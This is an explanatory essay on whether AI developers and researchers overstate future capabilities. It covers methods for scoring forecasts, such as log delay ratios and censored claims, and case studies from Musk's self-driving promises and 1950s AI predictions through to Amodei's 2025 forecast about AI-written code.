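# Do AI engineers overstate what their software will be able to do, and how can forecasts correct for it?

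## What counts as overstating, and how the error is measured

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system will do a named task, at some reliability, under some conditions, by some date. Developers are a main source of such claims, partly because they know things about their systems that outsiders do not. A developer overstates when the system does less than claimed, or does it later. A single miss proves little, so people who plan around developers' forecasts need to know whether the errors tend to go in one direction. If they do, planners who know the size of this bias can correct for it. If results arrive early about as often as late, planners can only allow a wider margin.

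Developers' forecasts also reach governments. In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (The National, 2025). That November, more than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They objected that she had relied on remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises the letter as saying that such remarks reflect commercial incentives rather than peer-reviewed evidence. A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing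 that progress had been faster than older forecasts. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the executives' speculations also made it into the Commission's AI Continent plan.

A commercial incentive is a good reason to check a forecast, but it does not show how wrong the forecast is, or even whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Later evidence also could not settle whether von der Leyen's sentence was right, because it gives a date but no task. Two people could examine the same AI systems at the end of 2026 and reasonably disagree about whether those systems "approach human reasoning".

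### The parts of a claim

A checkable claim specifies a task, reliability, conditions and a date, and it can be right on one and wrong on another. In October 2016, Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, said that a Tesla would drive itself all the way from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (CleanTechnica, 2026). No Tesla made the trip that way until January 2026, when a small team led by the investor Alex Roy did it in a 2024 Model S. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reported that the car covered 3,081 miles in 58 hours and 22 minutes, partly through snow, with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software doing all the driving.

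Musk was right about the task but wrong about the date by about eight years. Reliability is harder to score because he didn't specify how reliable the software would be. A demonstration needs only one success, and Roy's team had tested successive versions of the software against Musk's claim before it got its first run without an intervention. If the 2016 statement meant that Teslas would make such trips routinely, one good run is little evidence that it came true.

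The conditions also matter, because people who could take over were in the car throughout. A few weeks earlier, an owner named David Moss had driven from Los Angeles to South Carolina without intervening, and the title of Tesla's account of that trip, *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), describes the system as supervised. Roy accidentally switched the system off once by touching the wheel. Hurd did not count this as an intervention, but under a stricter rule the claim would have stayed open. Anyone scoring a set of claims has to settle such rules beforehand and apply them to every claim.

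### Forecasts, goals, promises and sales claims

A statement that software will be able to do something "by the end of 2017" can be a forecast, a goal, a promise or a sales claim. Only a forecast directly states what the speaker expects to happen. A goal is what the speaker will try to achieve, and a team that meets all its goals has probably chosen easy ones. A promise gives someone else the right to complain if it is broken, so a prudent speaker leaves some slack in it. A sales claim tells a buyer what the money will buy. Listeners often treat goals, promises and sales claims as forecasts, and speakers do not always correct them.

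Tesla's case shows that the difference between a forecast and a goal can matter in court. In 2022 the company sold an option called Full Self-Driving Capability for $15,000, though no Tesla on the road could fully drive itself. Customers sued. Tesla's lawyers answered that failing to realise "a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a ‘failure’ — but not fraud* (2022). The lawyers ascribed to Tesla a goal where buyers had seen a description of a product, or at least a forecast. The courts have not settled whether Tesla's advertising misled buyers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held that California buyers could not sue as a class, because they had not shown that all of them had seen the disputed statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling left the merits open, according to Scarcella in *Une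 cour d'appel américaine bloque des recours collectifs*. By 30 October the drivers had asked the full court to intervene, as Chiem reported in *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* (2026).

Even a sincere forecast is ambiguous if it is a single number. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a garage that tells a customer a repair will take four and a half hours. The mechanic may mean the best case, the most likely case, or a time that would be enough for 99% of such repairs, and the customer cannot tell which. The book also uses an illustrative record of 1,000 drives to work. The most common driving time is about 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the drives take 30 minutes or less. A driver who wants to be 90% sure of arriving on time has to allow 55 minutes.

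The same arithmetic applies to AI. If completion times have the long tail of delays that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, an engineer who gives the single most likely date for a result will be late more often than early, even without misjudging anything. A listener who thought the engineer had an even chance of meeting that date will see a bias. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by stating a probability with the date, such as p50 for a date they think they are as likely as not to meet, or p90 for one they are 90% sure of meeting.

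### Who is speaking

An engineer forecasting their own system knows its faults in detail and controls part of the remaining work. A researcher forecasting the field, such as the year when a system will first do some task, controls almost none of that work and does not need to know who will succeed. An executive speaking for a company may draw on its engineers' reports, but addresses investors, customers and regulators at the same time.

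Forecasts from one kind of speaker are therefore weak evidence about another. Musk's missed dates show what an executive predicted, not what Tesla's engineers expected. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the customers' lawsuit could lead to testimony from employees about what Musk knew when he made his forecasts. Tesla asked for private arbitration, which would keep such testimony secret. Outsiders can usually check an executive's public date against the outcome, but seldom against the date used inside the company. Without the internal date, they cannot tell whether the engineers were too hopeful or the executive announced an earlier date than the engineers had estimated.

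### Bias, scatter and overconfidence

Bias is an average error in one direction across many forecasts, and scatter is the spread of the individual errors around that average. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen use two projects to show how the size of errors differs from their direction. If one time forecast is 10% too high and the other is 10% too low, the average size of the error is 10% but the bias is zero. A correction factor helps against bias but not against scatter, because it makes some of the scattered forecasts better and others worse.

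A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's record supports, as when someone's 90% ranges hold the true value only 65% of the time. An engineer whose central dates are right on average, and so unbiased, may still be overconfident because the ranges are far too narrow, and should widen them. Another engineer may give ranges so wide that they nearly always hold the true date, but with that date almost always in the later half. This engineer is biased but not overconfident, and should shift the ranges later.

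None of these terms describes a motive. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen stress that a forecast can prove overoptimistic even if the forecaster is not an optimist by temperament, because the forecaster lacked knowledge, miscalculated or had bad luck. The forecaster may also have misled people deliberately, but a late result alone cannot establish that.

### The delay ratio

For claims with a date, a simple measure of error is the delay ratio: the time a result actually took, divided by the time the claimant gave it. Musk allowed about 14 months in October 2016, and the drive took about 111, so the delay ratio is roughly 8. A ratio of 1 means on time, and a ratio below 1 means that the claimant was too cautious. (Some claims fix the date and predict a level, such as a test score by December. The error is then the predicted level minus the level reached.)

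Plain averages of delay ratios mislead. Take two claims, one of which takes twice as long as stated and the other half as long. In proportion these errors are equal and opposite, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, which looks like a 25% delay. Logarithms remove the distortion. With base 2,

log delay ratio = log₂ (actual time ÷ claimed time),

so that "twice as long" scores +1, "half as long" scores −1, and the two average to zero. Each further point is another doubling, which puts Musk's drive at about +3. To turn an average back into a ratio, one raises 2 to its power. Another base would change the units and nothing else.

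Counting in hours or months has the same problem in a more extreme form, because a task can overrun by any amount but cannot finish early by more than its planned length. In an example from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, a task planned at 30 hours that takes ten times as long overruns by 270 hours, while one that takes a tenth of the time saves only 27. These errors cancel on the logarithmic scale, but whoever pays for the work still pays for 303 hours instead of the planned 60. An average log delay ratio of zero means that the claimant has no proportional bias. That is the right test for bias, but the whole programme of work can still finish late when the average is zero.

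The next difficulty is how to score claims that have not come true. The example here uses five invented claims by one company, scored four years after it made the last one, claim E.

| Claim | Months claimed | Months taken | Delay ratio | Log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 0.67 | −0.58 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 1.50 | +0.58 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| E | 6 | 48 so far, unfulfilled | at least 8 | at least +3.00 |

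Claim E has no final delay ratio, but it is already 42 months overdue, so its ratio is at least 48 ÷ 6 = 8 and its logarithm at least 3. With E included, the average logarithm is at least (−1.00 − 0.58 + 0.58 + 1.00 + 3.00) ÷ 5 = 0.6, and 2 to the power 0.6 is about 1.5. On this record, the company's results take, on average, at least 1.5 times as long as it says. Without E, the average logarithm is zero and the company appears to have no bias. Leaving out overdue claims will tend to hide some bias in any real record, because the missing claims are the ones with the worst delays.

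Statisticians call a case like E censored because the observer knows only that the true value exceeds some number. The average of 0.6 is therefore a minimum. If the result arrives a year later, at 60 months, the average rises to about 0.66, and if it never arrives, there is no finite average. The median of the five logarithms is +0.58, a ratio of 1.5, regardless of when or whether E comes true.

Claims whose date has not yet passed should be left out, even if they have already come true. Suppose the company had also made several ten-year claims two years ago. The only ones with a known delay ratio today would be those that came true very early, so including them would make the company's record look better than it is. Counting only claims whose date has passed, whether or not they were fulfilled, avoids both problems.

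### Inside and outside views

A record of past claims can also help with the next forecast. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. An inside view starts from the case at hand. An engineer lists the remaining faults, estimates how long each will take to fix, and adds up the times. An outside view starts from how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. These might be the delay ratios of the last twenty features that the same team announced. An inside view uses knowledge that outsiders lack, but it leaves out problems that nobody has thought of yet. It is also prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own task to take less time than similar tasks have taken. An outside view accounts for unforeseen problems because the past durations include the delays they caused. The difficulty is choosing the reference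 class. A forecaster assessing Musk's 2016 claim might have used Tesla's earlier delivery dates, other companies' dates for driverless cars, or ambitious software projects in general. Narrowing the class makes the examples more like the case at hand but leaves fewer of them.

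## What AI researchers predicted from the 1950s to the early 2010s

AI forecasts go back to the 1950s, and they form the longest record available for judging new forecasts by how earlier ones turned out. Several of the best-known forecasts were wrong by decades, and critics often cite the record as proof that the field promises too much. But those forecasts came from a handful of people, and some of the quotations and statistics that circulate about them are inaccurate.

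### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Linguists at Georgetown University had prepared the sentences and a 250-word dictionary, and six rules covered every sentence. The rules used number codes in the dictionary. When the computer reached *mayor* in the phrase *gyeneral mayor*, code 110 made it check the previous word for code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the computer reversed the two words and printed "major general".

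*701 Translator* (1954), IBM's press release for a demonstration of machine translation, quotes Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project. He said that within five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He also cautioned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, and compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first short flights at Kitty Hawk.

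Reporters repeated the optimism more readily than the warnings. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that nearly all of them reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The New York Herald Tribune added that the machine would eventually choose the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron" in a sentence about a woman who parks her plane and goes home to do housework. Hutchins found no evidence that the linguists had predicted this.

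In the mid-1960s, the American agencies that funded machine translation research asked a committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to review it. Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that standard, he wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". His evidence was the Georgetown project's attempt to produce translations after eight years of work. Nelson (1967) reported the same finding from the committee's final report, published in November 1966. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding of the field for some twenty years.

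Dostert had allowed at most five years, and almost thirteen had passed, so his delay ratio was already above 2.5. He had said "several languages", and the committee could not find one for which the claim held, though he could have replied that "important functional areas" meant something narrower than general scientific text.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made four ten-year forecasts in a 1957 talk that he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year. The table gives a separate score for each, along with scores for the main dated forecasts that Simon, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good made in the following years. For forecasts still open in late 2026, the delay ratio is a minimum.

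| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 4 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will find and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Came true decades late | about 4 to 7 |
| Simon, 1957 | Critics will see considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test | none |
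| Simon, 1957 | Most psychological theories will be computer programs | 1967 | Has not happened | at least 6.9 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened | at least 3.3 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Machines will master nearly all parts of intellect | "a generation", so about 1992–97 | False in 1997, arguable in 2026 | about 2 or more |
| Good, 1970 | Someone will build an "ultraintelligent machine" | about 1994, give or take 10 years | Has not happened | at least 2.3 |

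Only the chess forecast can be scored clearly. The score for the theorem forecast depends largely on how much of the work the machine has to do. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but people had posed it decades earlier. AI systems have since both found and proved important results, and if Simon meant that a machine would do both, the ratio is closer to 7. The music forecast leaves open which critics have to agree, and how many. The psychology forecast depends on what psychologists choose to write, which no advance in computing could guarantee.

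Scoring a forecast only on its date misses part of the mistake. Luke Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he writes that some of the first AI researchers thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thinking. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Someone in 1957 who predicted that date correctly but shared the researchers' belief would still have been badly wrong about AI in 1997.

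I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was more careful about uncertainty than most forecasters of his time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off explosive progress in science in 1978. In 1965 he called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, in the twentieth century. By 1970 he had settled on about 1994, with a range ending in 2004. His description of the machine had changed, but eleven years after his first guess, the central date was 24 years away instead of 20. The 1965 statement gave only better-than-even odds, so one failure does not refute it. The 1970 forecast is a clearer miss, since no such machine had been built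 by the end of its range.

Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Nobody could have defended this description of AI in the 1990s, but one can in 2026, at least for purely intellectual work, though a critic would ask how many compartments count as few.

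### Two quotations that mislead

In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the passage is about comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do what it is relatively best at. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough and changeable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

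Taken literally, Simon said that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, and he was wrong. The context shows that he was not predicting mass unemployment, but that does little to defend his claim, which he introduced with the word "technologically". Comparative advantage can leave people in a job even if machines are able to do it.

A more problematic quotation, attributed to Minsky, comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". Darrach wrote that other researchers had called this somewhat wishful, and that a common remark was "give us 15 years".

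Minsky denied making the statement at the time and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and spent much time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the team had not demonstrated anything for him. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

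Minsky's account is also questionable. He recalled believing that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years if researchers worked hard. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing such a range is from 1981, and the range is hard to reconcile with what Minsky wrote in 1967. The safest course is to leave the three-to-eight-year forecast out of his record and keep the 1967 one, which he published under his own name.

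### The researchers who expected less

The optimists had critics at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Pierce, who would later chair the translation review, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, if properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, but he gave no date. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

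Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, spoke on the same panel. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Muehlhauser considers these expectations reasonable even in hindsight, but histories of AI hype rarely mention them, unlike Simon's forecasts.

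The first known survey on the question, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Michie reported their opinions in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Of the responses, 27% were 20 years or less, 32% were 20 to 50, and 42% were more than 50. Muehlhauser takes these percentages from *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, which presents them more clearly.

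So nearly three quarters of the respondents expected to wait longer than Simon had suggested in 1960. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. She adds that there seem to have been only five options, so people who meant 35 years may have rounded up to 50. No machine had adult human intelligence in 2022, so 59% of the respondents predicted it too early. Still, if the median respondent meant 50 years, the delay ratio by late 2026 is only about 1.1, compared with 4 for Simon's chess forecast.

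The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed in 1972 but weaker evidence for 1957. By 1972 the respondents had seen the translation projects fail, and Muehlhauser reads several histories as showing that most AI researchers had grown wary by the early to mid-1970s. We know little about what the typical researcher believed in the first decade, because the vast majority of early publications make no dated predictions.

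### Dreyfus and McDermott

The most substantial early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stagnated. Researchers had taken the early results as the start of continuous progress, but Dreyfus thought that progress would end because people do not solve hard problems the way the programs did. A program of the time worked through possible moves by explicit rules, while a good chess player notices at once which part of the board matters and ignores most of the alternatives. Similarly, a listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus argued that if these abilities do not consist in following rules, more rules and faster computers will not reproduce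 them.

AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's criticism. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of discussing areas where he had "neither sensitivity nor knowledge". Papert also made the serious objection that, although being human does not feel like being a computer, introspection is a poor way to settle what machines can do.

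Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers until he read Dreyfus's original report. He concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the day. That wording overstated Dreyfus's case, and it matters when scoring his predictions. Read literally, some of those claims have turned out false, since today's AI systems run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well.

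The AI researcher Drew McDermott explained how programmers can fool themselves even when they aren't trying to sell anything. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he imagined a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The researcher is assuming what he still has to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether the researcher could convince himself or anyone else that G0034 did some part of understanding. One of his examples of a misleading name was the General Problem Solver, by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw. McDermott thought the name had caused needless excitement about a program that solved puzzles.

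This is an error about what a program does today, but it carries over into forecasts. A researcher who believes that a program already understands a little will estimate how long it takes to get from a little understanding to a lot. If the program understands nothing, the estimate starts from the wrong place, and care with the remaining steps will not correct it.

McDermott returned to the subject in 1984, when he moderated a panel of senior researchers. Companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists to one narrow task. He warned that excessive expectations might end in disaster, which he called an "AI Winter". Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of those years was mostly about these commercial products, not human-level AI. He counts only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends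 in computing power.

### Ninety-five predictions and two mistakes

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess AI predictions using data instead of anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if it included probabilities, and the median if it came from a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

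The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years, so many of them had to be wrong. They also clustered around dates 16 to 25 years after they were made. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala count as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, and they rejected the theory.

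Their most quoted conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert, as Darrach did. Five people, including Good, appeared in both groups.

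Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) argued that there were still other reasons to doubt expert forecasts of human-level AI: the experts contradict each other, many past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that people rarely become good at tasks like this, where they must predict a one-off event and get almost no feedback on their guesses.

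Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation and found differences. Among researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, uses a cleaned version of the same data with 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This fits the idea that people who build a technology expect it sooner, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. Neither date has passed, and the earlier one may turn out to be closer, so the difference does not show that the builders were too optimistic.

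The second mistake is an inference from failed predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, with a spread of time horizons similar to that of the whole collection. They inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors as earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this is a selection error, because predictions with short time horizons fail first.

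An invented example, similar to one by AI Impacts, shows the problem. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted human-level AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. If it has not arrived by the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have two from 1990 and one from 2000. That makes three failed 10-year predictions, two failed 20-year predictions and one failed 30-year prediction, even though forecasters chose each horizon equally often.

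Now suppose that nine more people make predictions in 2010, and that all eighteen predictions then have the same 3:2:1 mix as the failures. There must be nine 10-year, six 20-year and three 30-year predictions in total. The earlier forecasters made three of each, so the new ones must have made six 10-year predictions, three 20-year ones and no 30-year ones. Therefore, if failed predictions look like all predictions, recent forecasters have probably behaved differently from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The distortion would be small if the predictions had much shorter horizons than the gaps between them, but in the real data both are around twenty years.

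AI Impacts compared old and new predictions directly, whether or not they had failed. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar time horizons. But the six from before 1980 all had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. The earliest public forecasters therefore seem to have been unusually optimistic.

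Forecasters gave similar horizons before and after 2000, which AI Impacts treats as weak evidence that they ignore what they learn and simply name a date about a generation away. This is reasonable because someone who believes that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in every future year will expect the same wait however many years have passed, and need not be irrational.

### Judging one forecaster

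None of these people left enough independent forecasts for an average log delay ratio to mean much. Simon's four forecasts of 1957 came from one talk and one view of how minds work, so they are closer to a single observation than to four, and we can't tell from them whether he was habitually optimistic or was wrong once about something important. Good made several forecasts, but all of much the same event. Their misses do show that intelligent people with deep technical knowledge could still make large errors.

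The recorded predictions may also not represent what most AI researchers expected. After Armstrong posted a follow-up paper on famous predictions, a reader objected that cautious experts from the 1960s would never have become famous. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong called the point very valid, but replied that polls at conferences, where fame plays no part, also show overconfidence. The wider collection is not a random sample either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

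AI Impacts found that people give dates roughly a decade earlier in public statements than similar people do in surveys. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts. A planner who hears one researcher announce a date in public therefore has some reason to expect the researcher's colleagues to give later ones. This is a reason to ask them, but it doesn't show how wrong the researcher is.

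The record contains the least evidence about engineers who forecast their own systems. Simon, Good and Minsky predicted what a whole field would achieve over decades, using methods nobody had yet invented. Dostert comes closest to a present-day developer, because he was extending a system his team had just shown to work and was forecasting only three to five years ahead.

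## How AI forecasts made between 2021 and 2026 turned out

Simon, Minsky and Good gave dates a decade or more away for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Since 2025, the heads of AI companies have given dates only months away for systems their own staff were building, and several of those dates have passed. Over roughly the same years, researchers have asked panels of experts and experienced forecasters precise questions about AI, and have begun to publish how accurate the forecasts were. Company leaders have tended to expect progress too early, while most panels have underestimated it, at least for test scores and revenue.

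### Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he also said that programmers would still have to decide what an application should do and whether its design was secure.

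The twelve-month statement contains the word "may", so no outcome could prove it wrong. Some of the press dropped that qualification, including Fortune (2025), where a photo caption reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code a year later. The 90% prediction is firmer and had a deadline of 10 September 2025, but anyone scoring it has to decide whose code counts.

If Amodei meant all the code written anywhere, he was almost certainly wrong. Nobody measures that share directly, but Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported that Google put the AI share of its own new code at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Thubron's *Anthropic says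 more than 90% of its code is now written* lists figures for nine other companies, from 20–30% at Microsoft to 84% at the financial company Chime, and warns that they do not all count the same thing. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports that a 2026 survey by the software company JetBrains found that AI generated 47% of new code. On this reading, the prediction had probably still not come true after 19 months, which makes the delay ratio at least 3 even against the six-month end of Amodei's range.

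There is a case for judging the prediction less harshly. The blogger John Gruber had expected to laugh at it a year later, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of the lines written that day, because people were using it to write programs that nobody would otherwise have written. He had no measurement to support this. But if programmers go on writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines for new programs, AI writes 90% of the code without taking over any of the programmers' work. The percentage therefore depends on how much extra code people generate, as well as on how much human work AI replaces.

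A narrower reading of the prediction covers only Anthropic's code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed this version seven months after the prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using private conversations with employees and Amodei's public statements. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning lines added to code that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If all useful code was counted, including scripts run only once, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood judged the prediction false because it thought most listeners would take it to mean merged code.

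Measured against 50%, Amodei's figure was about 40 percentage points too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the merged code before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. A sceptic who predicted no change would therefore have been more than 45 points too low, so Amodei was closer, although he was wrong about the date.

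Redwood also scored Amodei's missed forecast as a probability. It interpreted "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months and a 65% chance of success within six months, which left 35% for the failure that occurred. A forecaster who had given failure a 70% chance would have put twice as much probability on the right outcome and scored one bit better (log₂(0.70 ÷ 0.35) = 1). Redwood guessed that its own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, though Redwood had not stated a probability beforehand. One bit is a small margin, and on a single forecast it could easily be luck.

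Later figures for Anthropic come from a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code (Fortune, 2026); a podcast interview with Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer (Thubron); and the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*).

| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts |
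|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged lines |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company |
| May 2026 | Rao | "90%-plus" | The company's code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's report | More than 80% | Merged code |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the code |

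If the prospectus's measure counts, Amodei's prediction came true for his own company within 18 months, a delay ratio of up to 3 against the six-month limit. The share may have crossed 90% a few months earlier. However, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution. A contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so the share may still be below 90% by the earlier measure. Redwood had expected the prediction to take 9 to 15 months to come true, so its forecast was probably a little early too.

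Employees' spoken figures were higher than the written ones. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood objected to this claim more than to the missed date. It advised giving little weight to off-the-cuff statements and more to precise figures in official documents. Cherny's remark supports the advice, since he put the share near 100% four months before the company put it at more than 80%. Insiders can overstate what AI already does as well as what it will do, so someone other than the person who made a prediction should also score it.

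### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements.

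That gives a delay ratio of about 1. But "plausible" is weaker than "likely", and the presenters had warned that they might be completely wrong about the dates. The announcement is better evidence that OpenAI can meet a goal it sets itself than that its leaders forecast well. That evidence is stronger if the company said in advance what an intern would be able to do.

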